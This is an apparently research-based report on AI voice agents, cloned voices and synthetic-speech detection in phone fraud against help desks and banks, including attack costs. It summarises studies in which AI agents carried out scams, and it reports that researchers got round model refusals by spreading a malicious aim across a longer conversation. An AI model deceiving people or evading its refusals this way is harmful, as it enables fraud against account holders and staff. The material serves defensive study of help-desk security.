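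Just over half of the participants (124) gave away the information. The rate was 77% among those who had only been asked to act professionally and 33% among those who had watched a video about protecting information and learned that attackers had phoned the company before. These warnings specified what to withhold, which may be why they worked better than the general warning in the listening test.

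Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. This is encouraging for help desks, because a written procedure gives staff a similarly polite way to delay. An agent who says every reset requires a callback doesn't have to accuse anyone of lying or decide whether the voice is real.

Noticing the AI did not reliably protect people. After learning that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Since 52% had disclosed information, at least a third of all participants must have disclosed information and also said they had noticed the AI. Some of them may have noticed only on a later call or overstated what they had noticed. Others may not have found an automated caller suspicious, since companies use them too.

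ViKing's conversation had obvious flaws. In a quarter of calls, its delay before replying averaged more than about two seconds. It interrupted people who spelled out a password or stopped to look something up, which would be a serious handicap with support staff who need time to find a record. It also invented facts. When one participant asked for the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call.

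A malicious call cost $0.39 on average, mostly for synthetic speech. Figueiredo and colleagues divided this by the success rates to estimate that a successful call cost $0.50 with the least cautious participants and $1.16 with the most cautious. These figures exclude the work of choosing and researching victims. The researchers didn't have people make the same calls, so the experiment can't show whether the software was more persuasive than a human.

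The success rates don't transfer directly to help desks. The participants risked nothing by reading out invented details, whereas a help-desk employee might lose their job. The secretary also already had what the caller wanted, but a help-desk caller must first supply information and then persuade someone to change an account. The fall from 77% to 33% probably applies to help desks better than either figure does, since support staff also receive instructions about what they may do for a caller.

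Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested whether an agent could carry out the technical steps of a fraud while talking. The researchers played victims who readily handed over passwords and codes, and the agent used them on real websites. It succeeded in 36% of 25 attempts. Many attempts failed because the agent misheard a username or password. An agent calling a help desk could also mishear a temporary password read out by staff.

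Successful frauds cost less than $0.75 each on average, with costs ranging from $0.12 for a cryptocurrency theft to $2.51 for a bank transfer. But Fang and colleagues counted only the cost of successful runs. The bank transfer worked once in five attempts, so if each failure cost as much as a success, the total cost per success was about $12.50. The victims did not resist, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can resist an AI caller.

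### Refusals, speed and naturalness since then

Language models sometimes refuse to help with fraud, and both teams had to get round refusals in 2024. In *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025), three widely used models refused 84–100% of the time when a single request stated the malicious aim openly, but only 17–32% of the time when software spread the aim over a longer conversation.

Badhe then had the models attempt complete scams in text against scripted software that played compliant, sceptical or cautious victims. Llama 3 completed roughly 70% of them, GPT-4 60% and Claude 3.7 just under half. Badhe reports success rates such as 59% for sets of 20 runs, which can only produce multiples of 5%, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. A run counted as a success if the model completed its planned steps without refusing or losing track of the conversation. No real person was deceived, and the scripted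 victims could not behave as unpredictably as people do.

In the more useful comparison, human raters read 50 of these conversations and 50 transcripts of real scam calls. On a five-point scale for persuasiveness, they gave the models 3.6 and the real criminals 3.9. More capable models have since replaced all three, and these may converse better but may also refuse more often.

Synthetic voices have become more natural. In the 2026 listening game, players identified 75.4% of clips from an older type of speech system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. Progress in conversation is harder to measure. The listening tests used recordings, so they didn't test delays or interruptions. By October 2024, Fang's team could use a model with a built-in live voice mode, which should shorten the pauses that exposed ViKing as an AI, but they didn't report its response times.

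In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted by text for seven days with a human and with a language model. They trusted the model more and were more likely to comply with it, with 46% doing so. Of 22 participants, 20 correctly identified the model, but only after learning that one of their partners was an AI. The study is a poor guide to short calls with staff who have other callers waiting, but it may be more relevant to an attacker who builds a relationship with an employee before asking for help with a reset.

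Contests at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, come closer to real conditions. DEF CON's *Social Engineering Community Vishing Competition (SECVC)* describes teams that call actual companies from a soundproof booth and try to extract information. In 2024 the organisers added a match between humans and AI. IT Brew's *Def Con's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024) reports that two AI experts built the automated caller. Stephanie Carruthers, the IBM tester, was one of the two human callers.

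According to KnowBe4's *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, a blog post by one of the builders, the software achieved 17 objectives in 22 minutes and the humans achieved 12. But Carruthers told Kosinski that the humans had narrowly won. Both accounts could be right, because the contest was decided on points and harder objectives may have earned more. Carruthers also said the software had collected details of people's computer systems and persuaded some people to visit websites.

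This is good evidence that an automated caller could get information from unsuspecting employees in 2024, even against strong human competition. But one 44-minute match can't establish which side was better, and neither account describes an attempted password reset. The conference later held a contest between automated callers. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, by the winning team, confirms that they also made live calls.

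### Authorised tests with cloned voices

Astranova and Issa (2024), in *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?*, describe a test that Mandiant ran on a client in late 2023. With consent, the testers cloned the voice of someone on the client's security team and called employees who were likely to recognise it. A security administrator who reported to that person answered, "Hey boss, what's up?" After the caller cited a problem with the company's remote-access software, the administrator ignored two security warnings and ran a malicious file.

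The test shows that a cloned voice can deceive a subordinate who knows the real person, even in a live call, and that security staff can be deceived too. It is less clear how much the clone contributed. The testers also faked the number on the administrator's phone, and the greeting suggests that the number had already identified the caller as the boss. A recent outage at the software's supplier made the story more believable. The call might have succeeded without a clone, using an impressionist or the same caller with a bad cold.

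In another test, described in TechTarget's *Real world AI voice cloning attack*, the caller claimed that IT was doing maintenance and asked an employee to enter a number in his login app. The employee, who had worked there for 15 years, complied, which gave the tester access to his email. In both tests the caller posed as a colleague to deceive an employee, so neither shows whether a caller posing as an employee could get past the help desk.

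Tests by NCC Group may have come closer. In *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, Alobera, López and Lasa report that callers using live voice conversion got clients' staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. But they don't identify the staff who made these changes, or say how many attempts the callers made or how many failed. The callers were also experienced social engineers who faked their phone numbers and had studied how the client worked, so they might have done just as well in their own voices, as Carruthers's team did at IBM's clients.

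Employees can resist a good imitation without recognising it as fake. In *Deepfake Defense* (2025), which draws on the company's own test with a cloned voice, IOActive advises that "a familiar voice is not identity". The paper describes an attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive, which an employee stopped by asking a question that only the real executive could answer.

### The missing experiment

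The table compares each experiment that involved a live or simulated conversation to a call in which an attacker asks a help desk to reset an account.

| Experiment | Who dealt with the caller | Did the caller have to pass as an account holder? | Comparison with human callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024 | Volunteers playing a secretary | No | None |
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | The researchers | No | None |
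| Badhe, 2025 | Scripted software | No | Ratings of real scam transcripts |
| DEF CON match, 2024 | People who didn't expect the call | Not reported | One human team |
| Mandiant's test, 2023 | A security administrator | No, as a manager | None |
| NCC Group's tests | Clients' staff | Probably, in some calls | None reported |

No experiment in the table combines an automated caller, trained support staff and a known identity check. Support staff could be harder to fool than volunteers because they have a procedure, or easier because they handle resets all day and want to keep calls short, and results from people playing secretaries can't show which.

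A direct test would have voice agents call the support desks of organisations that had agreed to take part. The researchers would create accounts for fictitious employees or customers, so that a successful reset harmed nobody. Staff would know that test calls might come during the year, but not when. They would also need a promise that nobody would be disciplined for failing.

A person speaking normally, a person using voice conversion and a voice agent would each make the same requests. Comparing the two human callers would show the effect of voice conversion. Comparing the voice agent with the person speaking normally would show how much an attacker gains or loses by automating the call. Each kind of caller should have all the required facts in some calls and lack one in others, because a fluent voice may matter most when an answer is missing. The researchers would record whether the desk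 made the change, which checks the employee skipped and whether the employee became suspicious.

The most informative desks to test are those where human callers succeed about half the time. A desk as lax as the biggest carriers in the Princeton audit would let every caller through, and one that always calls back on a known number would let none through, so testing either wouldn't show whether the voice makes a difference.

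The test would need more calls than any demonstration so far. If human callers succeeded 50% of the time and voice agents 30%, about 90 calls by each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If voice agents succeeded 40% of the time instead, each group would need to make nearly 400 calls. Staff at a single organisation might realise they were being tested if they received that many calls, so several organisations would have to take part.

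IBM, Mandiant and NCC Group already get paid to try to deceive clients' staff by phone. They could publish pooled results without naming anyone, giving the number of attempts and successes and whether the caller used AI. These results would at least include the calls that failed, though they wouldn't amount to a controlled experiment, because testers choose their methods to suit each client.

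## Tests of voiceprints and of software that detects synthetic speech

Software can compare a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, or search a call for traces of speech synthesis that people miss. Neither method can dependably verify a caller on its own. In one 2026 experiment, cloned voices passed between 43% and 83% of voiceprint checks. The best detectors now make very few errors on public test recordings, but when synthetic callers are rare, most alarms from even a good detector are false.

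### How a voiceprint check works

A customer first enrols by giving the bank samples of speech. HSBC's *Voice ID* page for the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man tells customers to confirm their telephone security number and then say "My voice is my password" up to five times. Software measures features of the sound, such as how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies, and turns them into a list of numbers. Australian Government Architecture's *Services Australia voice biometric solution* calls the result a "mathematical model" of the person's voice.

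When the customer next calls, the software makes a second list from the new speech and calculates how similar the two are. A common measure treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x is the stored voiceprint and y is the list from the new call. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software accepts the caller if the similarity reaches a threshold, which the company running the help desk can often set. Amazon's AWS documentation page *AuthenticationConfiguration* describes a threshold setting from 0 to 100.

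Two samples from the same person never match exactly, because people catch colds and call from noisy streets. A high match threshold therefore turns away some genuine customers (false rejection), while a low one lets in more impostors (false acceptance). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. If it is 2%, the software at that threshold accepts 2% of impostors and rejects 2% of genuine customers. Researchers like this measure because it summarises a system's performance in one number, but a bank would rarely choose that threshold. NIST explains that operators usually favour a low rate of false acceptance because a rejected customer can try again or use another method.

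Falling back on security questions can undo the benefit of a voice check, because an attacker who fails the check may then get to try the questions. MoneySavingExpert (2016) reported that if customers failed the voice check twice, the British bank First Direct asked them about things such as a recent transaction. Lloyds Bank still offers security questions to anyone its system doesn't recognise, according to its *Voice ID* page.

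### Cloned voices against voiceprints

Researchers have long known that voiceprints are vulnerable. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2015 study in which voice-morphing software, using a few minutes of the target's speech, got past 80–90% of checks. By 2023 a journalist could get past a voice check with a free or cheap online service.

In Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, Joseph Cox describes cloning his own voice from about five minutes of speech and playing the clone to Lloyds' phone system. The system rejected the clone several times before accepting it. Cox also had to enter his date of birth. He could then get his balance and a list of recent transactions, details that bank staff might ask about on a later call.

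Two other journalists had similar results that year. OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023) records that Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal got past her bank's voice check. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that a Guardian journalist got into his own account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, with a clone made from four minutes of audio.

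All three attacked their own accounts, so they had good recordings and knew the personal details. Their tests prove that a clone can pass, but don't measure how often it would. Lloyds told Vice that it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers, and that Voice ID had significantly reduced phone banking fraud. HSBC UK (2021) reported that the rate of attempted telephone fraud had halved in a year, and credited its own voiceprints with protecting £249 million. Neither bank published a comparison with similar customers who had no voiceprint. Voiceprints could still plausibly reduce fraud by criminals who speak in their own voices, because the software rejects nearly all of them.

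Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers, using 20 minutes of genuine speech from each. They tested the clones on a voice-recognition model with a threshold that let in only 0.01% of impostors speaking in their own voices. Clones from two text-to-speech systems passed 56.2% and 82.7% of the time. Those from a voice conversion system passed 43.1% of the time, which is still more than 4,000 times the rate for ordinary impostors.

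The abstract refers to commercial systems, but Hong and colleagues tested a model they trained themselves from a published research design. They did not send the clones over a phone line, and most people do not have 20 minutes of clean speech online. A bank's system could do better, particularly if it also runs a detector.

A bank that asks every caller for the same sentence makes the attacker's job easier, because the attacker can prepare the sentence in advance and doesn't need software that can hold a conversation. Going back to knowledge questions would not necessarily be safer, since fraudulent callers passed them about half the time at the financial institutions Pindrop studied.

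### What detectors look for

A detector of synthetic speech scores each recording for how artificial it seems and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. It doesn't need the identity of the supposed speaker. Older detectors measured features that researchers had picked by hand, such as the energy in particular frequency bands. Newer ones learn the differences between real and synthetic speech from thousands of examples.

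Some of these differences come from the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound. It can leave small breaks in the timing of the sound waves or distort the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. Hong and colleagues examined their detector's mistakes and concluded that it had relied too heavily on such traces. Some newer generators produce natural rhythm and breathing and leave different traces, which the detector had never learned.

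*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, argues that detectors had reached near-perfect scores on many research datasets by learning shortcuts. For example, if the fake clips in a dataset have shorter silences than the real ones, software can score well by measuring silence. The researchers removed silences from their own recordings to prevent this.

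Phone lines cause two problems for detectors. A traditional line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so it removes any traces of synthesis at higher frequencies. The codec that compresses the call can also make a real voice seem artificial. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports a detector that recognised almost every fake in a large test but did badly on genuine speech that compression had damaged. Software that removes background noise can have a similar effect, according to *AUDDT* (2025), which describes tools for testing detectors. A customer with a good noise-cancelling headset could therefore trigger a false alarm.

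Background noise can hide the traces of synthesis. Replaying the synthetic voice into the phone through a loudspeaker can also hide them, by adding room echo and distortion from the loudspeaker.

### Laboratory results and harder conditions

The best-known public test is ASVspoof 5, a research competition held in 2024. Its main test set has 680,774 recordings, with 16 kinds of attack that entrants were not given for training and 11 kinds of compression or transmission. The organisers' paper, *ASVspoof 5* (2024), explains that some attacks include changes designed to fool detectors. The best entry had an equal error rate of 2.59%, against 29.12% for a standard detector the organisers supplied for comparison.

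Commercial detectors have since improved on this. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 0.14% for its authors' own company's detector and cites an academic leaderboard that lists four competitors at between 0.38% and 0.79%. Phone compression now seems to be a much smaller obstacle on these recordings. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024), by one of the competition's entrants, reports an error rate of 1.17% on clean speech but far worse results on speech compressed with an 8-kilohertz version of the Speex codec. Neural Defend's error rate with narrowband Speex was 0.10%.

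However, ASVspoof 5 uses recordings of people reading books aloud, and few customers talk to their bank like that. Error rates also depend on the type of generator. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall error rate of 3.60%. The rate varied more by attack (0.48% to 7.74%) than by codec (2.88% to 4.48%).

The table puts laboratory results next to results from harder conditions. Lower figures are better throughout.

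| Test | Measure | Laboratory or familiar condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, unfamiliar generators | Equal error rate | 0.83% | 24.84% |
| Hong and colleagues, background noise | Equal error rate | 0.83% | 16.24% |
| The same, after training with added noise | Equal error rate | 0.53% | 2.55% |
| Selvarajan and colleagues, ASVspoof 5 | Equal error rate | 0.05% without compression | 0.29% with a codec for low-bandwidth calls |
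| Delgado and colleagues, staged bank calls | Fakes missed at 1% false alarms | 15.3% on research datasets | 11.8% when fed directly into the phone; 23.7% through a loudspeaker |

The rate for unfamiliar generators comes from only 326 clips, so the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. But the measured rate is about 30 times the rate for familiar generators, far too large a gap to be due to chance. Noise looks easier to deal with, because adding it to the training data removed most of the extra errors, while developers can't train on a generator that doesn't exist yet.

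Microsoft's test is the closest to a real call centre. Eighty people in different parts of the world played customers and fraudsters on calls to bank agents, using their own phones and synthetic voices of their choice. Delgado and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech. It detected 88.2% of the synthetic voices fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. The detector was trained partly on fake speech that the researchers had sent through real phones, and versions trained only on ordinary research datasets did much worse.

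The same paper shows that a detector with a low equal error rate can still miss many fakes when it is set to raise few false alarms. On most of ASVspoof 5, Microsoft's detector had an equal error rate of 3.8%, but it missed 33.8% of the fakes when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. A bank that asks a vendor only for the equal error rate won't learn how many fakes the detector misses at that setting.

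Replayed speech remains difficult to detect. On EchoFake, a collection of speech played through loudspeakers and recorded again, earlier detectors had equal error rates of 38–56% (random guessing would give 50%). Selvarajan and colleagues say that their detector at least halved the best published error rate on every test with a comparable result. It was still less accurate on EchoFake than on ASVspoof 5.

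Independent results over phone lines would be especially useful to help desks. Podonos, which runs a leaderboard with secret answers, has made two telephone-quality versions of its 4,524 test clips, but *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) notes that nobody had published results for them by November 2026. Neural Defend's detector classified 99.93% of the original clips correctly, all but about three.

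### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a help desk receives 100,000 calls, 100 of which use synthetic speech, and its detector catches 90% of synthetic voices but raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine ones. The detector will flag 90 synthetic calls and 999 of the 99,900 genuine calls, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms will be correct.

Catching every synthetic voice would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 9%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. With the error rates that Neural Defend's detector achieved on ASVspoof 5, the desk would get about 100 correct alarms and 158 false ones, so 39% would be correct. The share also depends on how common synthetic callers are. If one call in 67,000 is a fraud with a synthetic or replayed voice, as Pindrop's 2024 figures imply, only about one in 750 of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

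When the software flags a caller, it makes more sense for the help desk to pause the request and use a check that doesn't depend on the voice than to hang up. Hanging up on every flagged caller would cut off hundreds of real customers. If the extra check took five minutes, 1,089 alarms would add about 91 hours of staff time per 100,000 calls, which a large contact centre could probably manage.

If a help desk already makes a strong identity check before every password reset, an alarm from the detection software shouldn't change whether it grants the reset. The alarm could still be a reason to keep the recording of the call. Investigators rarely have reason to test a caller's voice, so even a few hundred saved recordings could help show how often attackers use synthetic speech.

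Software that detects synthetic speech does not identify the caller. Even a perfect detector would pass a human impostor who spoke in his own voice, as the callers in the 2023 casino attacks seem to have done. Agents may need reminding of this, because a green light on the screen can look like proof of identity.

Some genuine customers also use synthetic speech, for example because of a disability. Lloyds Bank advises people who use speech synthesisers not to set up Voice ID, because some machines share the same voice. A detector would probably flag these customers on every call, even if its average rate of false alarms were low. The desk should agree with them in advance on another way to verify their identity and note it on the account.

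### NIST's rule and the banks' response

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4 (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025), prohibits voiceprints. Its section on authentication states: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." The rule covers voice as proof of identity, so it doesn't stop an agency from running a synthetic-speech detector on its calls.

NIST allows other biometrics, such as fingerprints, but only together with a physical device, and the user must have a non-biometric alternative. A system must accept no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate the real user. The model that Hong and colleagues attacked met that limit, at least on the data they used to set its threshold, but still accepted many of the clones. NIST also recommends testing systems against deliberate forgeries and accepting fewer than 7% of them, and the least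 successful clones in the experiment passed at about six times that rate.

The guidelines are for US federal agencies and do not bind private banks, but some public figures have pressed banks to act. After the journalists' tests in 2023, Senator Sherrod Brown asked six large US banks what they were doing about cloned voices, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some institutions still accepted voiceprints (Fortune, 2025).

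Lloyds, HSBC and the US brokerage Schwab still offered voice identification in 2026, and the Australian tax office was still enrolling callers, according to its privacy notice (ATO, 2026). Banks have also added other checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes bankers working on further verification because of voice and video cloning. Lloyds told Vice in 2023 that it was introducing measures against synthetic voices but didn't say what they were.

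Some technology companies are withdrawing from the voiceprint market. Amazon scheduled its call-centre service to end on May 20, 2026, and Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that it directed customers to Pindrop's product. Google removed its own service from its website in July 2025. In *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025), the consultant Matt Smallman said that the risk to a supplier's reputation had grown as synthetic speech became harder to detect. He also said that the two companies' products had never suited the largest banks, so cloned voices were probably only part of the reason they withdrew.

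Microsoft has brought out a new version of its voiceprint software, although Smallman expected the company to fade from the market. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announced voiceprints for contact centres from September 15, 2026, with one-time codes and knowledge questions as optional extra checks. A code sent by text message would stop an attacker who has only a clone of the customer's voice, but not one who has taken over the customer's phone number.

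## What an attack costs and what limits its scale

In experiments, an automated phone call usually cost less than a dollar. Yet in February 2026 a criminal group offered women $500 to $1,000 for each call to an IT help desk, so it apparently needed something cheap synthetic speech didn't provide. Cheaper calls make more targets worth trying, but an attacker still has to obtain personal data and turn access into money, and repeated failures can alert the help desk.

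### Prices for callers, software and insiders

The offer came from Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, an alliance of Scattered Spider, ShinyHunters and Lapsus$. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026), a brief for the security company Dataminr, reports that the group posted the offer on a public Telegram board, promised to pay upfront and said it would supply scripts. This is an advertised price, and the brief doesn't mention any woman who took the job or any help desk that received such a call.

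Software that handles the calls is also for sale. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform sold on criminal networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. It emails people a fake security alert with a phone number. When someone calls, a voice agent works through a ten-part script to obtain a six-digit login code. ATHR comes with fake login pages for eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

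ATHR therefore targets account holders, who have the code and can be talked into reading it out. A voice agent calling a help desk would have to answer identity questions, and the description by Abnormal AI, which sells email security, doesn't suggest that ATHR can do this. The company saw a dashboard with 243 interactions but doesn't report how many victims gave up a code. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) advises treating all prices in this market as rough guides, because many services are short-lived or repackage public models at a markup.

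An attacker can pay a carrier employee instead of calling the carrier. McNamara reports that the price in Carter's case was $1,000 to $2,000 per SIM swap. In the U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Jonathan Katz*, the price of a carrier manager's username and password is $5,000 plus a share of the profits. Prosecutors sought to recover only $4,426 from Katz, so he may have received less than his accomplice promised.

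Offers to employees vary even more. *Scammers Are Tempting Telecom Employees with $300 Bribe Offers* (Truță, 2024) describes texts to T-Mobile and Verizon staff. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile rep receives shocking request in a text message* reports a later offer of $500 per swap, which the employee refused. Check Point's *Cyber Criminals Are Recruiting Insiders in Banks, Telecoms, and Tech* reports rewards of $10,000 to $15,000 for telecom staff who help with SIM swaps. The amount in a text sent to many employees may be a first offer, while the larger sums may cover several swaps or an unusually rich victim.

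| What the attacker buys | Price | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call to an IT help desk | $500–$1,000 | February 2026 | Advertisement |
| The ATHR platform | $4,000 plus 10% of profits | April 2026 | Advertisement |
| A SIM swap by a store employee | $1,000–$2,000 | 2018–2019 | Payments described in court documents |
| A carrier manager's login | $5,000 plus a share of profits | May 2021 | Agreement described in a charging document |
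| A SIM swap by a carrier employee | $300, later $500 | 2024 and after | Offers by text message |
| A telecom insider's help with SIM swaps | $10,000–$15,000 | Not stated | Reported rewards |
| A ready-made SIM swap at T-Mobile | $1,000–$1,500 | Late 2022 | Advertisements to other criminals |

The last row comes from KrebsOnSecurity, which found that swaps at AT&T and Verizon often cost more than twice as much and were offered for sale far less often. This suggests that those two carriers were harder to deceive or bribe at the time.

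The price of a bribe is also a rough test of whether automated calls work on carriers. If an employee will reliably move a number for $1,500, automated calls at $1 each are cheaper even if only one in 1,000 succeeds, leaving aside the cost of research. Attackers with software that good would have little reason to pay insiders, so bribe offers should fall. The prices in the table show no clear trend, but they come from such different kinds of evidence that a real fall could be hard to see.

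### Why criminals still hire people

Criminals could hire callers cheaply long before they could use AI. From 2007 to 2010, Dmitry Naskovets ran CallService.biz from Belarus and later Prague, supplying English and German speakers who posed as bank customers. In InvestmentNews' *An identity thief breaks down the art of emptying your bank account* (2015), he says he made up to 30 calls a day and charged either about $20 per call or a percentage of the transaction. About a third of the calls failed. American Express once had the real cardholder on another line and asked both men the same questions, but accepted Naskovets as the cardholder because he was reading the answers from a screen.

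The U.S. Department of Justice's *Belarusian Operator of International Identity-Theft Website Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* (2012) says the service helped over 2,000 thieves commit more than 5,000 frauds. Those figures may be inflated, since they closely match the site's own advertisements, which claimed 2,090 customers and 5,400 calls. According to the release, thieves wanted a choice of callers because bank staff were supposed to check, for example, that someone calling about an American woman's account spoke English and sounded like a woman.

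Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters may have advertised for women for the same reason. Miller-Osborn suggests instead that the group wanted voices unlike those help-desk staff had learned to expect from attackers, but this is a guess. Help Net Security's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters seeks women for vishing attacks* notes that earlier arrests and court cases involving two of the three groups mostly concerned young men.

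Those young men could have used voice conversion to sound like women, or had a voice agent make the calls for a tiny fraction of the price. The advertisement is some evidence that, in early 2026, an experienced group didn't trust such tools with a live call to a help desk. The group may instead have been short of people who could persuade help desk staff, and advertised to women because it had already recruited most of the men it could find. Voice conversion doesn't help with that shortage, because a person still has to do the talking.

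The advertisement is much weaker evidence that AI voices fail. A hired caller can speak through voice-changing software. Recruits also take on some of the legal risk, and the group can drop them after a bad call. The advertisement may have been partly for publicity, and it dates from February, before the latest speech software came out.

Attackers also combine human callers with software. ATHR can send a call to a voice agent or to a human operator who has an AI assistant on screen. VPNCentral's *Caller-as-a-Service Turns Scam Calls Into a Structured Fraud Economy*, which summarises research by the security company Flare, describes a market for hired callers that still depends on stolen data. Rapid7 finds that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as translating messages and sorting stolen files.

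### When a call pays

An attacker who wants money should make a call only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. If p is the chance of success, V the value the attacker obtains from a success and c the cost of the research and the call, then

expected profit per attempt = pV − c

and the attacker breaks even when p = c/V. Suppose that a successful reset is worth $30,000 and, for the moment, that research is free. A human caller who charges $750, the middle of the advertised range, must succeed more than 2.5% of the time. An automated call that costs $1 needs a success rate of only about 0.003%, or one in 30,000.

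This comparison, which makes automation look 750 times better, leaves out most of the costs. The table adds them one at a time, using assumed figures. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Costs included | Break-even for a $750 human call | Break-even for a $1 automated call |
|---|---|---|
| The call alone | 2.5% | 0.003% |
| $50 of research per target | 2.7% | 0.17% |
| Half the proceeds lost to partners and laundering | 5.3% | 0.34% |
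| $100 per attempt for the risk of arrest | 6.0% | 1.0% |

With all costs included, the break-even success rate for an automated call is one-sixth of the rate for a human call, which is still a considerable advantage. At a help desk that lets 3% of impostors through, an attacker would lose money with a hired caller but make a good profit with software, if the software could also reach 3%. The advantage could disappear if software persuades far fewer agents than a person does.

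The $100 for arrest is an assumed one-in-10,000 chance of arrest per attempt multiplied by $1 million, the assumed value to an attacker of avoiding prison. Nobody knows the real chance, but sentences can be long. In November 2026 a US court gave a British man six years for a conspiracy that hacked at least a dozen companies and stole over $11.6 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026). Some attackers may give this risk little weight. Allison Nixon, a researcher who has worked on investigations of phone-phishing gangs, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that English-speaking cybercriminals tend to fear robbery by other criminals more than arrest.

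Cheaper calls matter less when the success rate is already high. Suppose Naskovets's clients gained $3,000 from a successful call, the price of a watch a thief might order with a stolen card. With two calls in three succeeding, the expected gain was $2,000 per call, against a fee of $20. Cutting the fee to $1 would have raised their profits by about 1%. The scarce input was good stolen data, which his clients had to supply.

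Automation matters most when attackers can take little from each victim. The Record's *Member of group connected to multimillion-dollar cryptocurrency theft sentenced* reports losses ranging from under $2,000 to over $5 million for individual SIM-swap victims. To break even on $2,000 thefts, a $750 call has to succeed 37.5% of the time, and a $1 call only 0.05%. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a SIM swapper, Golshan, who obtained about $82,000 from some 500 people through SIM swaps and payment fraud, an average of $164 each. At $750 a call, an attacker would lose money on such victims even if every call worked.

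Golshan took the opposite approach in his other scheme, posing as Apple support staff and taking between $2,000 and $389,000 from each of five victims. An extra few hundred dollars for a skilled caller is a minor expense for someone who can find such targets.

### What fifty calls achieve

An attacker can also make a low success rate pay by trying again. If each call has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 calls is

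1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

On average, the 50 calls produce one success, worth $30,000 in the earlier example. At $750 a call, a gang with hired callers spends $37,500 and loses money. At $1 a call, the total is $50, and adding $50 of research per call raises it to only $2,550.

The calculation works for calls to 50 unrelated desks. It can fail badly for 50 calls to the same desk, because a 2% success rate can have different causes. Agents everywhere might make a mistake once in 50 calls. Or 2% of desks might have no proper check and let every impostor through, while the other 98% let nobody through. In the second case, 50 calls to one desk have the same 2% chance of at least one success as a single call, while calls to 50 different desks still have a 64% chance.

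Lohn (2026) argues in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that a defence that stops one cyberattack will usually stop every copy, but that AI could change this by making each attempt different. In phone impersonation, an AI voice agent could vary its story and manner on each call. That may help against a staff member's judgement, which varies between people and over the day, but it doesn't help if the desk requires a fact that the attacker lacks.

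Real desks fall between these extremes. Another call may reach a more lenient agent, and the attacker may learn from each failure which question comes next. But if an agent writes "caller failed security" on the account, anyone who calls about it that week is less likely to succeed, including the real owner.

For independent attempts, Lohn gives the chance of at least one breach as

L = 1 − (1 − q^n)^N

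where q is the chance that a single defence fails, n is the number of defences and N the number of attempts. Two checks that each fail 14% of the time give roughly the 2% in the example. With a third check of the same strength, the chance of a success in 50 calls drops from 64% to 13%. The attacker would need about 357 calls to get back to 64%. Lohn concludes that a few extra defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks, provided the defences really are independent. A birth date and a home address from the same stolen file are closer to one check than two.

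Lohn also considers attackers who learn how to defeat each defence but risk discovery with every attempt. Suppose a help desk has two checks, each of which takes an average of 19 failed calls to beat. If the desk has a 5% chance of noticing the attack on each failed call, the attacker stays unnoticed through all 38 failures about 14% of the time. If the chance of noticing is 20%, that falls to about 0.02%. Logging failed calls and comparing them across agents could therefore be as useful as adding another security question.

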